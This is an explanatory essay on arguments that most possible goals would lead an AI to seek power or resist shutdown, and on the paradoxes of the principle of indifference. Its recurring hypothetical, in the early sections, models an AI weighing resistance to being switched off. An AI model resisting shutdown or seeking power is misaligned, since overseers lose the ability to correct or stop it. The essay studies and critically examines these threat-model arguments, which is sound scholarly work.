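# Claims about what "most goals" favour, and the paradoxes of the principle of indifference

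## What does it mean to say that most goals favour something?

Arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence often include a claim of the form "most possible goals would lead an agent to do X", where X is seeking power, resisting shutdown or deceiving its makers. People who argue this way want to predict that an AI will probably do X, even if nobody knows what its goals are. For the claim to be true, the goals that lead to X must outnumber or outweigh those that don't. But there are infinitely many possible goals, and nobody has surveyed them. Philosophers of probability have struggled for well over a century with the closely related problem of how to assign probabilities to possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule that seems obvious, giving every possibility the same probability, produces different answers depending on how one lists the possibilities.

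### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the argument about AI its standard form as a pair of theses. The first is the orthogonality thesis: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents ..." More or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, and such skill can serve any end. An agent could be brilliant and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, work out digits of pi for ever, or fill the future with paperclips.

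Bostrom allows some small exceptions. A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent one that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. A more important caveat, in a footnote, is that the thesis concerns logical possibility. It does not imply that any given goal would be easy to put into an agent, or tell us which goals are likely.

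The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. Bostrom argues that some things would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He lists survival, keeping one's present final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Survival is the clearest example, since an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi or count grains of sand will get further if it is still running next year. The thesis may apply even to modest goals. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to keep checking that there are 32, as long as the checking didn't interfere with anything it cared about.

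The wording of the thesis varies. Within a page, Bostrom moves between "almost any" final goal and "a wide range" of them. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence, write of strategies that are useful for the "vast majority of possible terminal goals" ("terminal" is another word for final). Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses "most". But a wide range of goals need not be a majority of them, just as dogs come in a wide range of breeds but are a tiny share of the world's animals. A prediction about an agent with unknown goals needs the stronger claim about the share of goals.

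Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent will do. If its designers can reliably give it a goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If it is a copy of a human brain, it may have inherited the human's motives. Failing both, the convergent means may let us predict something even if we know "virtually nothing" about the agent's final goals. Defenders of the argument think we are in this last position, which is why they reason about possible goals rather than the AI's actual goal. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that AIs built with current methods can end up with an enormous variety of final goals, and that researchers can hardly predict or shape which. They compare the AI to a driver, since drivers are going to all sorts of places but almost all of them have to stop for fuel. However, drivers are an actual population that one could count, and there is no such population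 in the AI case.

### Goals as utility functions

Goals must be defined precisely before sets of them can be compared in size. A goal is usually represented by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When an act could lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the sum of their numbers, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. In the standard model, the agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. Tarsney points out that this is an assumption about how an agent pursues its goals, and that it leaves their content entirely open.

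Suppose operators are about to switch an AI off. It can comply, or it can resist, with a 0.8 chance of staying on. This example covers only goals for which successful resistance is the best outcome and failed resistance the worst, with utilities set at 1 and 0. (The choice of scale doesn't affect which option a goal favours.) Resisting then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The utility of complying, *v*, can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. A goal favours resisting if *v* is below 0.8 and complying if *v* is above 0.8.

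Here, a goal "favours" an act only if the act is the best option once all its costs and risks are counted. This is a much stronger claim than that the act would be useful if it succeeded, and a claim about most goals can predict behaviour only if it uses this strict sense. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the example of money. Being a billionaire might well help Gallow pursue various ends, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become one, because the wealth is not worth the time it would take. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, likewise distinguishes what would help an agent reach its goals from what the agent will in fact pursue. Thorstad adds that an argument for catastrophe must also show that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

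### Possible goals and the goal an AI will have

People often confuse the claim that most possible goals favour the act with the forecast that a particular AI will probably have a goal that favours it.

The forecast does not follow from the claim about possible goals. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of twenty letters, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Yet twenty letters in a row from a newspaper are hardly ever gibberish, because newspapers do not choose letters at random. Forecasting what a newspaper will contain requires some knowledge of how strings get into newspapers. Similarly, a forecast about an AI needs a probability distribution over goals, an assignment of probabilities (adding up to 1) that reflects how this AI gets its goal. If the developers' methods produced a *v* above 0.8 nine times out of ten, the right forecast in the shutdown case would be compliance, whatever most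 possible goals favour.

Gallow states the assumption needed to get from a claim about most goals to a claim about what an agent is likely to favour. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that, without careful planning, we should treat the agent's desires as "sampled randomly from the space of all possible desires". This sets aside a concern Gallow considers fair, that training an agent for a task might make it likelier to want to do that task than to want any of the countless other things it could want. Tarsney treats the second claim as a paraphrase of the first, saying that if most final goals make some means rational, then an agent with "randomly generated" final goals will more likely than not pursue it.

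Tarsney does not think that this alone shows an actual AI to be dangerous. The argument also requires that developers will find it hard to be confident, before they deploy an agent, that training has removed the tendency, and that a superhuman agent that valued power would threaten catastrophe. This version of the argument does not require a firm forecast, because a default tendency that nobody can rule out would be worrying enough. But the "default tendency" is still a tendency of agents with *most* possible goals, so the problem with "most" remains.

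The claim about possible goals may not be a plain fact like the fact that most letter strings are gibberish, which we can establish by counting because there are finitely many strings.

### Why counting does not settle it

The share of positive whole numbers that are even depends on the order in which the numbers are taken. There are infinitely many even numbers and infinitely many numbers altogether, so counting gives infinity divided by infinity, which the physicist Alan Guth (2007), in *Eternal inflation and its implications*, calls "a meaningless ratio". The usual answer of one half comes from taking the first *N* numbers in their usual order, finding the share of even ones among them, and letting *N* grow. If the numbers are instead ordered 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, every number still appears exactly once, but the share of even numbers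 among the first *N* approaches one third.

Schiffrin and Wald (2012), in *Measure and Probability in Cosmology*, use the same example. They grant that one could call the usual order more "natural", but argue that it is an extra input that doesn't come from the numbers or the counting. Such a choice can greatly change the result. They considered an infinite collection of possible histories for a simple model universe and asked what share of them includes a long burst of early expansion, at least 60 rounds of growth by a factor of about 2.7. To get a definite share, one can ignore universes above a cut-off size at an early time, then raise the cut-off without end. This gives about 0.99996. If the cut-off applies to size at a late time instead, the share is around 10⁻⁸⁰. Physicists had published both kinds of answer, each from a cut-off that looked reasonable.

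Some claims about "most" members of an infinite set make sense. Most whole numbers are greater than a million, whatever order they are listed in, because only finitely many are not. This reasoning does not apply to goals. Gallow proves that whenever two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires make the first more rational and infinitely many make the second more rational.

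The shutdown example has this feature. Infinitely many values of *v* lie below 0.8 and infinitely many lie above it. Each *v* above 0.8 can be paired with 4 × (1 − *v*), so that 0.9 goes with 0.4 and 0.95 goes with 0.2. Every goal that favours complying then has exactly one partner that favours resisting, with none left over on either side, so counting the goals gives a tie.

"Most of these goals favour resisting" has a definite meaning only once somebody has chosen a measure, a rule that gives sets of possibilities a size. One such measure is length along *v*. The stretch from 0 to 0.8 is four times as long as the stretch from 0.8 to 1, so by this measure 80 per cent of these goals favour resisting.

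So the claim about possible goals already needs a measure, and the forecast needs a probability distribution. People may confuse the two claims partly because dividing any measure with a finite total by that total gives something with the mathematical form of a probability distribution. But to treat the result as how likely an AI is to have any of the goals, we need a further reason to believe that the chances match the sizes the measure assigns.

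### The principle of indifference

An old rule seems to supply both the measure and the reason. John Maynard Keynes named it the principle of indifference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), because he found the existing name, the Principle of Non-Sufficient Reason, clumsy. He wrote that if we have "no known reason" for asserting any one of several alternatives over the others, then "relatively to such knowledge" the alternatives "have an equal probability".

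The six faces of a die, for example, form a partition, which is a division of the possibilities into separate cases that together cover everything. We have no reason to expect one face over another, so each gets a probability of one sixth. The physical symmetry of the cube and a long record of throws also support this number, but the principle doesn't require such evidence. As John Norton explains in the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 0628 Paradox* course notes, applying the principle means treating "no reason to favor", by itself and in every case, as if it meant "equal probability".

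The principle of indifference seems well suited to agents with unknown goals. If we know virtually nothing about an AI's final goals, we have no reason to expect one over another, so the principle makes them all equally probable. In the shutdown case, where *v* varies continuously, it gives equal probability to intervals of *v* of equal length, and the AI resists with probability 0.8. We thus get both a measure over goals and a forecast from ignorance alone. Not everyone who defends instrumental convergence relies on this simple version. Tarsney, for example, deliberately assumes something weaker than a uniform distribution. But reasoning of this kind makes it tempting to go straight from "we have no idea what it will want" to "it will probably want something that favours resisting".

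Just after stating the principle, Keynes warned that it "may lead to paradoxical and even contradictory conclusions". In one of his examples, we want to know which country a man lives in, but we know nothing about the countries' areas or populations. We have no reason to prefer Great Britain to France, or Ireland to France. If those are the only candidates, each gets a probability of one third. But we also have no reason to prefer the British Isles to France, and on that partition France gets one half. Keynes did not think we could avoid this contradiction by treating the number of names we know for parts of a region as evidence of how many people live there. Joseph Bertrand's puzzle about a random chord of a circle and Bas van Fraassen's about a factory that makes cubes raise the same problem for continuous quantities such as *v*.

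We got the figure of 80 per cent by arranging the goals along *v* and giving equal lengths equal weight. We could instead arrange the same goals along another quantity, or divide the outcomes more finely than "complies", "keeps running" and "fails". Does the share of goals that favour resisting depend on how we describe the goals and outcomes?

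## Why does the principle of indifference give several answers to one question?

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand gave a simple example in his 1889 textbook *Calcul des probabilités*, which Futility Closet's *Bertrand’s Paradox* (2017) quotes in translation. Someone picks a number at random between 0 and 100. The chance that it is greater than 50 seems to be one half, because half of the range lies above 50. But the number is greater than 50 exactly when its square is greater than 2,500, and the square can lie anywhere between 0 and 10,000. Three quarters of that range lies above 2,500, so the chance now seems to be three quarters.

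The same thing happens in the shutdown example. The AI resists if *v*, the utility of complying, is below 0.8, so spreading probability evenly over *v* gives a 0.8 chance of resistance. But *v* is below 0.8 exactly when *v*² is below 0.64, and *v*² also runs from 0 to 1. If we know nothing about *v*, we also know nothing about *v*², so we could just as well spread probability evenly over *v*². That gives a 0.64 chance of resistance for the same AI and the same set of possible goals.

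Squaring may look like a trick, but many quantities have several equally ordinary descriptions.

### The cube factory

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made this point with a factory that produces iron cubes. In *Indifference*, a chapter of his *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the cubes have edges of up to 2 centimetres. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* uses simpler numbers. Its cubes have sides between 0 and 1 foot long, and we know nothing else about the factory. What is the probability that a cube has a side of at most half a foot?

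If we spread probability evenly over side lengths from 0 to 1 foot, the probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2. But we could also describe each cube by the area of one face, which lies between 0 and 1 square foot. A cube with a half-foot side has a face area of 1/4 square foot, so an even spread over area gives a probability of 1/4. We could also use the cube's volume, which lies between 0 and 1 cubic foot. A cube with a half-foot side has a volume of 1/8 cubic foot, so an even spread over volume gives 1/8. The cubes with sides of at most half a foot are the same cubes that have face areas of at most 1/4 square foot and volumes of at most 1/8 cubic foot, so we have given one event three different probabilities.

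For any positive number *k*, the side raised to the power *k* also runs from 0 to 1, and spreading probability evenly over it gives an answer of (1/2)ᵏ. A *k* of 0.1 gives about 0.93, and a *k* of 10 gives about 0.001. We can get any probability strictly between 0 and 1 by choosing *k*.

Knowing how the factory works would help. If a machine cut the cubes to a randomly chosen length, we would have a reason to apply the principle to side length. If it poured a randomly chosen amount of molten iron into an adjustable mould, we would have a reason to apply it to volume. Van Fraassen grants that more information about the factory could help, but he objects that the principle of indifference is supposed to work without it, since its purpose is to assign probabilities when such information is missing.

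### Stretching a scale

To see why the answers differ, we can work out what an even spread over the side implies about the volume. Call the side *L* and the volume *V* = *L*³. With an even spread, the chance that *L* is at most some number *l* is just *l*. The volume is at most *v* exactly when the side is at most the cube root of *v*. (Here *v* is a volume, not a utility.) So

P(*V* ≤ *v*) = P(*L* ≤ *v*^(1/3)) = *v*^(1/3).

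A probability density measures how thickly probability lies at each point on a scale, and the area under it over an interval is the probability of that interval. We get the density of *V* by differentiating the expression above:

*f*(*v*) = (1/3)*v*^(−2/3).

The probability density for volume is about 33 at a volume of 0.001 and falls to 1/3 at a volume of 1, whereas an even spread would have a density of 1 everywhere. The density is uneven because cubing squeezes the short sides together and spreads the long ones apart. Sides between 0 and 0.1 have a tenth of the probability, and their volumes are all below 0.001. Sides between 0.9 and 1 also have a tenth of the probability, but their volumes run from 0.729 to 1, more than a quarter of the scale.

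The general rule covers any new quantity *Y* that always rises, or always falls, as the old quantity *X* rises:

*f*_Y(*y*) = *f*_X(*x*) × |d*x*/d*y*|,

where *x* is the value of the old quantity that corresponds to *y*. D'Agostini (2015), in *Bertrand 'paradox' reloaded*, derives it in the same way, by working out the chance that *Y* is at most *y* and differentiating. The last factor is the length of the old scale that goes into a small step on the new one. If the old density is flat, the new one is flat only if this factor is the same everywhere, which means that the new scale is just the old one multiplied by a constant and perhaps shifted. An even spread therefore survives a change from feet to inches, but it does not survive squaring or cubing. Van Fraassen's explanation is that taking powers matches the values one to one without keeping equal intervals equal.

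Someone who spreads probability evenly over the side must therefore think the volume is as likely to be below an eighth of a cubic foot as above it, which is a strong opinion to hold about volumes when they know nothing about them. Spreading probability evenly over the volume instead doesn't help, because it gives the side a density of 3*l*², which strongly favours large cubes.

The problem also arises when neither description is more basic than the other, as length might be thought more basic than area and volume. Norton's *Problems for Probability* uses the example of the colours of light, which physicists describe sometimes by wavelength and sometimes by frequency. The ranges 400 to 500 nanometres and 600 to 700 nanometres are equally wide, so an even spread of probability over wavelength makes them equally probable. The same ranges correspond to frequencies of 600 to 750 terahertz and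 roughly 430 to 500 terahertz, so an even spread over frequency makes the first more than twice as probable as the second.

Keynes gave an earlier example in *A Treatise on Probability*, taken from an 1886 book by Johannes von Kries. Suppose we know only that a substance's specific volume, the space taken up by a unit of mass, is between 1 and 3. An even spread over specific volume makes it as likely to be below 2 as above. The substance's density is 1 divided by its specific volume, so it must lie between 1/3 and 1. An even spread over density puts the halfway point at 2/3, which makes the specific volume as likely to be below 1.5 as above.

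Keynes thought the principle gives several answers because the numbers are partly a convention. Specific volume and density both put substances in a definite order, one the reverse of the other. But equal steps on either scale, such as from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, need not be equal differences in the underlying property. A conventional scale can work well in physics, where any consistent choice will do, and still be no guide to probability.

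### The chord of a circle

Bertrand's most famous example is more complicated. Draw a circle of radius *R*, and inside it an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. A chord is a straight line joining two points on the circle. If we draw a chord at random, what is the probability that it is longer than a side of the triangle? (Bertrand asked for the probability that it is shorter, but later writers have mostly turned the question round.)

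A chord at distance *d* from the centre has length 2√(*R*² − *d*²), so chords closer to the centre are longer. Each side of the triangle is at distance *R*/2, so the chord is longer than the side exactly when *d* is less than *R*/2. Bertrand calculated the probability of this in three ways.

**Random endpoints.** This method joins two points chosen at random on the circle. Since the circle looks the same from every point on it, we can turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first endpoint. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than the triangle's side exactly when the second endpoint falls on the arc opposite the first, so the probability is 1/3. Norton, in *Bertrand's Geometrical Paradoxes*, gets the same answer from the three 60-degree angles at the corner, since only chords in the middle angle are long enough.

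**Random point on a radius.** We choose a radius and a random point on it, then draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer than the side if the point is in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.

**Random midpoint.** We choose a point at random inside the circle, with equal areas equally likely, and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle if the point is within half a radius of the centre. These points fill a circle with half the radius and so a quarter of the area, which makes the probability 1/4.

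For this question, the three constructions raise the same problem as the cube factory. Whether a chord is long enough depends only on *d*, and each method spreads probability evenly over a different function of *d*. With random endpoints, that function is the angle *a* between the line from the centre to an endpoint and the line from the centre to the chord's midpoint. This angle lies between 0 and 90 degrees, and its cosine is *d*/*R*.

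| Method | Quantity with an even spread | When the chord is longer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random endpoints | *a*, from 0° to 90° | *a* above 60° | 1/3 |
| Random point on a radius | *d*/*R*, from 0 to 1 | *d*/*R* below 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Random midpoint | (*d*/*R*)², from 0 to 1 | (*d*/*R*)² below 1/4 | 1/4 |

Another method is to spread the probability evenly over the length of the chord itself, from 0 to 2*R*. D'Agostini finds it curious that people rarely consider this. One could draw such chords by putting a compass needle on the circle, opening the compass by a random amount up to the diameter, and swinging it until the pencil meets the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than the side is then about 0.13.

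Shackel explains in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* why geometry does not settle the matter. Line segments have lengths and regions have areas, but a set of chords has no natural size of this kind. Each method therefore pairs the chords with things that do have sizes, such as arcs or regions of the disc, and uses those sizes. Shackel does think we can rule out random midpoints. All the diameters share one midpoint, so this method gives the set of diameters a probability of zero, although they sweep out the entire disc. This is not a good reason to single out that method, because the other two also give the diameters a probability of zero. The second of two random endpoints has zero probability of landing exactly opposite the first, as does a random point on a radius of landing exactly at the centre.

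Perhaps we were wrong to expect a single answer. According to *The Principles of Probability* (2025), the principle of indifference requires only that the distribution of chords stay the same when we rotate the circle. All three of Bertrand's methods meet this condition, so they don't contradict the principle. But the condition is weak enough to allow any probability *p*, since we can choose the chord's direction uniformly and then place the chord within *R*/2 of the centre with probability *p*. Read this way, the principle is consistent but doesn't answer Bertrand's question.

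### Splitting a list of cases

Bertrand blamed the conflicting answers on there being infinitely many cases. He argued that an instruction to choose at random among them is, in Shackel's translation, "not a sufficient indication" of what to do. But Keynes showed that the principle can also give conflicting answers when the list of cases is short.

Suppose we haven't seen the cover of a book. It is either red or not red, and if we have no reason to favour either, the principle gives red a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue. But the cover can't be more than one of these colours, so the three probabilities should add up to at most 1, and they add up to 3/2. If we instead list the cases as red, black, blue and any other colour, red gets 1/4. If we list ten named colours and "any other", red gets 1/11. Each longer list is a refinement of "red or not red",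 meaning that it splits at least one of the original cases into smaller ones.

The obvious reply is that "not red" combines several cases. This works well for playing cards. A card is either a spade or not a spade, but the probability of a spade is 1/4, because 13 of the 52 cards are spades. *On the Principle of Indifference* (2012), a defence of the classical theory of probability, attributes a similar reply to Keynes: "not a spade" divides into hearts, clubs and diamonds, while "a spade" doesn't divide into further suits. So perhaps we should always apply the principle to the finest partition, the one that can't be split any further.

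Norton points out that colours have no finest partition. We can keep halving any band of wavelengths indefinitely. If we try to avoid this problem by giving equal bands equal probability, we have to choose whether to measure the bands by wavelength or by frequency.

Even where there is a finest partition, giving its cases equal probability can prevent us from learning from experience. Suppose we draw two balls from an urn that holds black and white balls in unknown proportions. If we list the outcomes in order (black-black, black-white, white-black, white-white) and treat them as equally likely, two black balls have a probability of 1/4. If we instead treat the possible numbers of black balls (none, one or two) as equally likely, the probability is 1/3. The ordered list is finer, but under it, drawing a black ball first leaves the chance of black on the second draw at 1/2. Even after 99 black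 balls in a row, we should still think the next ball is as likely to be white as black. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap preferred equal probabilities for the numbers of black balls, partly because they let us learn from experience. After one black ball, the chance of another rises to 2/3. So the choice of partition affects how we should respond to evidence, as well as what we should believe before we have any.

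Two partitions can also conflict when neither refines the other. Norton imagines a diamond-shaped board of 13 squares, in five rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1. Somebody has chosen one square, and we don't know how. If we treat the rows as equally likely, the single squares at the top and bottom each get a probability of 1/5. Both are in the middle column, so that column gets at least 2/5. But the board looks the same turned on its side, so we have just as much reason to treat the five columns as equally likely, which gives the middle column only 1/5.

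### What the cases have in common

Each of these conflicts arises because probability that is spread evenly under one description is spread unevenly under another. The spread stays even if we give the colours French names, measure the cubes in inches, or split every case on a list into the same number of equally likely parts. It becomes uneven when a redescription splits some cases more than others, or stretches some parts of a scale more than others. The probability theorist Terrence Fine, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observed that someone who is truly ignorant about a set of alternatives is also ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions. So if the principle applies to one way of dividing the alternatives, it applies to all of them, but probability can't be spread evenly under all of them at once.

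The problems caused by splitting cases and by stretching a scale have different possible remedies. "Red or not red" is less detailed than a longer list of colours, so we can at least ask whether it leaves out a distinction that matters. The side length and volume of a cube contain the same information, since each determines the other, so advice to use the more detailed description cannot help us choose between them. Once we have settled on a finite list, we can count the cases, but a continuous quantity still needs a measure.

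In 1892, A. Nitsche proposed turning the second problem into the first by dividing a continuous scale into the smallest steps anyone could physically distinguish and counting those. Keynes replied that we often don't know how many such steps there are. Even if we did, he doubted that counting them would give us anything more than another conventional scale, like those of specific volume and density.

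The three writers drew different lessons from these paradoxes. Bertrand wanted to exclude infinite sets of cases from probability. Keynes, who knew that finite sets could also lead to contradictions, looked for a restricted version of the principle that would avoid them. Van Fraassen concluded that no rule of this kind can fix probabilities before we have evidence.

Bertrand concluded that the three answers to the chord question are neither right nor wrong, and that the question is badly posed. Most later writers agreed that we can't answer it until we are told which quantity to spread probability over. Van Fraassen thinks this reply gives up the principle of indifference, though it sounds like a defence of it. If we were told which quantity to use, we wouldn't need the principle, because its purpose was to determine that choice. Others, including the physicist E. T. Jaynes, have argued that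 the chord question does have one right answer.

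## Can the principle of indifference be repaired?

Bertrand's three answers contradict each other only if they answer the same question. Shackel therefore argues that a defender of the principle can resolve the chord paradox in exactly two ways. One is to show that Bertrand treated several questions, each with its own answer, as one, as Louis Marinoff tried to do in 1994. The other is to show that Bertrand asked a single question and that the principle, correctly applied, gives it a single answer, as Jaynes tried to do in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973). Keynes had tried a more general repair, a rule about which lists of cases the principle applies to.

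### Keynes's indivisible cases

Under Keynes's rule, we may treat alternatives as equally probable only if none of them divides into further alternatives of the same form, so "spade" and "not a spade" don't get a probability of 1/2 each.

The rule seems to fail for a coin weighted towards heads, because "heads" and "tails" look equally indivisible but aren't equally probable. *On the Principle of Indifference* replies that these outcomes can be divided further. Suppose a machine can launch a coin at ten different speeds, with either side facing up at the start, which makes twenty possible tosses. If a symmetrical coin lands heads on one toss, it lands tails when launched at the same speed with the other side up, so ten of the twenty tosses give heads. A coin weighted towards heads must land heads at one or more of the speeds whichever side starts facing up, so more than ten tosses give heads.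 The tosses are the basic cases, and they can be equally probable even though heads and tails are not.

This reply depends on knowing how the machine works and on the machine having only ten speeds. A real launch speed varies continuously, so we can always divide a range of speeds into smaller ranges and never reach indivisible cases. We still have to decide which scale to divide evenly, as with the cube factory.

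Even where the basic cases are clear, Keynes's rule can prevent us from learning from experience, because for the urn of black and white balls it favours the ordered list of draws over Carnap's list of the possible numbers of black balls. Henry Kyburg argued that the reasoning against "spade or not a spade" counts equally against Carnap's list, since in two draws "one black ball" covers two orders and "two black balls" covers only one. We also can't choose Carnap's list just because it lets us learn from experience, since Carnap proved that infinitely many other ways of assigning the probabilities do so too.

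### Marinoff's separate questions

Marinoff thought Bertrand had failed to specify how the chord is chosen. The procedure could start from points on the circle, outside it or inside it. Marinoff distinguished seven versions of Bertrand's question and allowed that there might be infinitely many. The principle of indifference gives each version one answer, so the paradox disappears once we know which version Bertrand meant.

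Shackel grants that this may show that the principle can work for some infinite sets of cases, which Bertrand had denied. But he doesn't think Bertrand's question was ambiguous. If someone asks how to get to the bank, the question is ambiguous when we can't tell whether they mean a riverside or a financial institution. Once we know they mean the riverside, the question is clear, even if there are several ways to get there. Shackel thinks Bertrand's question is clear in the same way. We know that he wanted the chance that a random chord is longer than the triangle's side, but the several ways he found of working it out give different answers.

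The principle was supposed to handle ignorance, so we could also apply it to our ignorance of how the chord was chosen. If Bertrand's three methods are equally likely, the probability of a long chord is the average of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4, which is about 0.36. Opening a compass by a random amount gives 0.13, and including this fourth method lowers the average to about 0.30. There are infinitely many possible methods, and Shackel argues that there is no natural way to measure sets of them, just as there is none for sets of chords. We would have to choose how to spread probability over the methods, then over the ways of spreading it, and so on without end.

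A supporter of Marinoff could reply that there is no such thing as a random chord in general, so there is no probability to find by applying the principle. Shackel concedes that by this stage the argument is "finely balanced". But van Fraassen's objection still applies, since the principle then helps only people who already know how the choice was made. In the shutdown example, we would need to know what process gives the AI its goals before we could ask how likely it is to resist.

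### Jaynes's straws

Jaynes thought the answer followed from what Bertrand left out. Bertrand didn't specify the circle's size, its position or the direction in which an observer faces, so if the question has a definite answer, that answer can't depend on any of these. More generally, Jaynes held that if we have the same information about two problems, we must assign the same probabilities in both. He thought it dangerous to judge by intuition that two events are equally likely, but legitimate to recognise that two problems are equivalent.

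Jaynes pictured the chords as long straws tossed onto a circle on the floor. Turning the circle makes no difference, so only the distance *d* from the centre to the chord matters. Every straw that crosses a smaller circle with the same centre also crosses the large one, and an observer who looks only at the small circle faces the same problem as one who looks at the large circle. Jaynes showed that the two observers can agree only if the chance that a chord lies within distance *d* of the centre is (*d*/*R*)^*q*, where *R* is the large circle's radius and *q* is some positive number.

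This condition rules out random endpoints. If the straws cross the large circle at random endpoints, a third of its chords are longer than the side of its triangle. But in a circle half as wide with the same centre, about 48 per cent of the chords made by the same straws are longer than the side of that circle's triangle.

The last step is to slide the circle a little to one side. If we count distances on one side of the centre as negative, this shifts the distances of all straws lying in a given direction by the same amount. Only an even spread over distance is unchanged by such a shift, so *q* must be 1. This rules out random midpoints, for which *q* is 2. A chord is longer than the triangle's side when *d* is below *R*/2, which has probability (1/2)¹, or 1/2. Jaynes's answer is therefore the one we get by choosing a random point on a radius.

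He and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested this by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a circle five inches across. They sorted the chords from 128 successful tosses into ten ranges of length, and the results closely matched the prediction. Jaynes argued that any other distribution would have to differ between neighbouring circles, and that hardly anyone could throw straws skilfully enough to produce such a difference. He admitted that a precise machine could produce any distribution. The experiment therefore supports 1/2 as the answer for people who throw straws clumsily, but it doesn't show that 1/2 is right when we have no idea how the chord was drawn.

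Jaynes also wanted to save the principle because it had succeeded elsewhere. Card players rely on it when they treat all poker hands as equally likely, and James Clerk Maxwell used it in the nineteenth century to correctly predict the viscosity of gases. Jaynes suggested that it works in such cases because equivalent problems must have the same answer. A question about poker hands leaves the order of the deck before the shuffle unspecified, so the answer must be the same for every order, and this gives the usual odds.

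Shackel objects that the straws change Bertrand's question. If we move a circle together with its chords, all three of Bertrand's methods give the same answers as before. Jaynes also requires that one straw lying across two overlapping circles should supply a chord to each, and that the chords of both circles should follow the same distribution. This is reasonable for straws on a floor, but nothing in Bertrand's question connects the chords of one circle with those of another. R-bloggers' *failures and uses of Jaynes’ principle of transformation groups* (2015) describes a similar objection by Drory, who argues that moving the centre of the circle changes the experiment, not just the observer's point of view. Drory adds that the result depends on one particular way of throwing straws, when one could instead attach them to darts and throw the darts.

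Jaynes also championed the maximum entropy principle, which selects the most uncertain distribution that fits what we know, as measured by entropy. If we have a finite list of cases and no other information, this gives equal probabilities. Shackel and Rowbottom (2020), in *Bertrand's paradox and the maximum entropy principle*, prove that the principle does not select a unique distribution for the chord. To apply it, we have to choose a measure for the chords, which the principle does not supply, and the choice affects the result.

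Shackel concludes that the paradox still refutes the unrestricted principle of indifference. He hasn't proved that no other principle could single out one answer, but he knows of none that looks promising.

### Cubes with a minimum size

Jaynes's approach does better with some versions of the cube factory. Suppose the cubes have sides between 1 and 2 feet, and we want the probability that a side is at most 1.5 feet. The face areas lie between 1 and 4 square feet and the volumes between 1 and 8 cubic feet, so we get a different answer depending on whether we spread probability evenly over side, area or volume. The log-uniform distribution gives the same answer for all three. It spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of a quantity *x*, which makes the density of *x* proportional to 1/*x*. If *x* ranges from *a* to *c*, the probability that it is at most some value *b* in that range is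 ln(*b*/*a*) divided by ln(*c*/*a*), where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Starting from | Range | Value when the side is 1.5 | Even spread | Log-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 1 to 2 | 1.5 | 0.500 | ln 1.5 / ln 2 ≈ 0.585 |
| Area | 1 to 4 | 2.25 | 0.417 | ln 2.25 / ln 4 ≈ 0.585 |
| Volume | 1 to 8 | 3.375 | 0.339 | ln 3.375 / ln 8 ≈ 0.585 |

The answers agree because the logarithm of a cube's volume is three times the logarithm of its side. Cubing stretches the logarithmic scale evenly, just as changing feet to inches stretches an ordinary one.

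The solution doesn't work for the original factory, whose cubes have sides between 0 and 1 foot and can be as small as we like. The area under 1/*x* between 1/2 and 1 is ln 2, or about 0.69. The area is the same between 1/4 and 1/2, between 1/8 and 1/4, and so on without end, so the total area is infinite. No constant multiplier can make the probabilities add up to 1, so the distribution can't be normalised. Choosing a smallest size fixes this, but the answer then depends on the choice. If the smallest side is a thousandth of a foot, the probability that a side is at most half a foot is about 0.90. If it is a millionth of a foot, the probability is about 0.95, and it approaches 1 as the minimum shrinks.

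Even for cubes between 1 and 2 feet, the log-uniform distribution doesn't give the same answer under every redescription. Suppose the factory packs each cube in a cubic box 1 foot wider than the cube, so that the boxes are between 2 and 3 feet wide. A cube with a side of at most 1.5 feet comes in a box at most 2.5 feet wide. If we use the log-uniform distribution for the boxes, the probability is ln(2.5/2) / ln(3/2), or about 0.55, whereas using it for the cubes gives 0.585. To get 0.585 we must already have decided that the answer should stay the same when we switch between sides, areas and volumes, but not when we switch between cubes and boxes. Jaynes's method requires us to supply a symmetry of this kind.

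In *Ignorance and Indifference*, Norton (2008) questions whether we are entitled to such symmetries. Jaynes argued that two people who measure an unknown time, one in minutes and the other in seconds, are in the same state of knowledge and so should use the same distribution. But Norton points out that both people know the number of seconds is sixty times the number of minutes. Similarly, someone who describes the cubes by side length knows that the range ends at 2, while someone who describes them by volume knows that it ends at 8.

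### Too many symmetries

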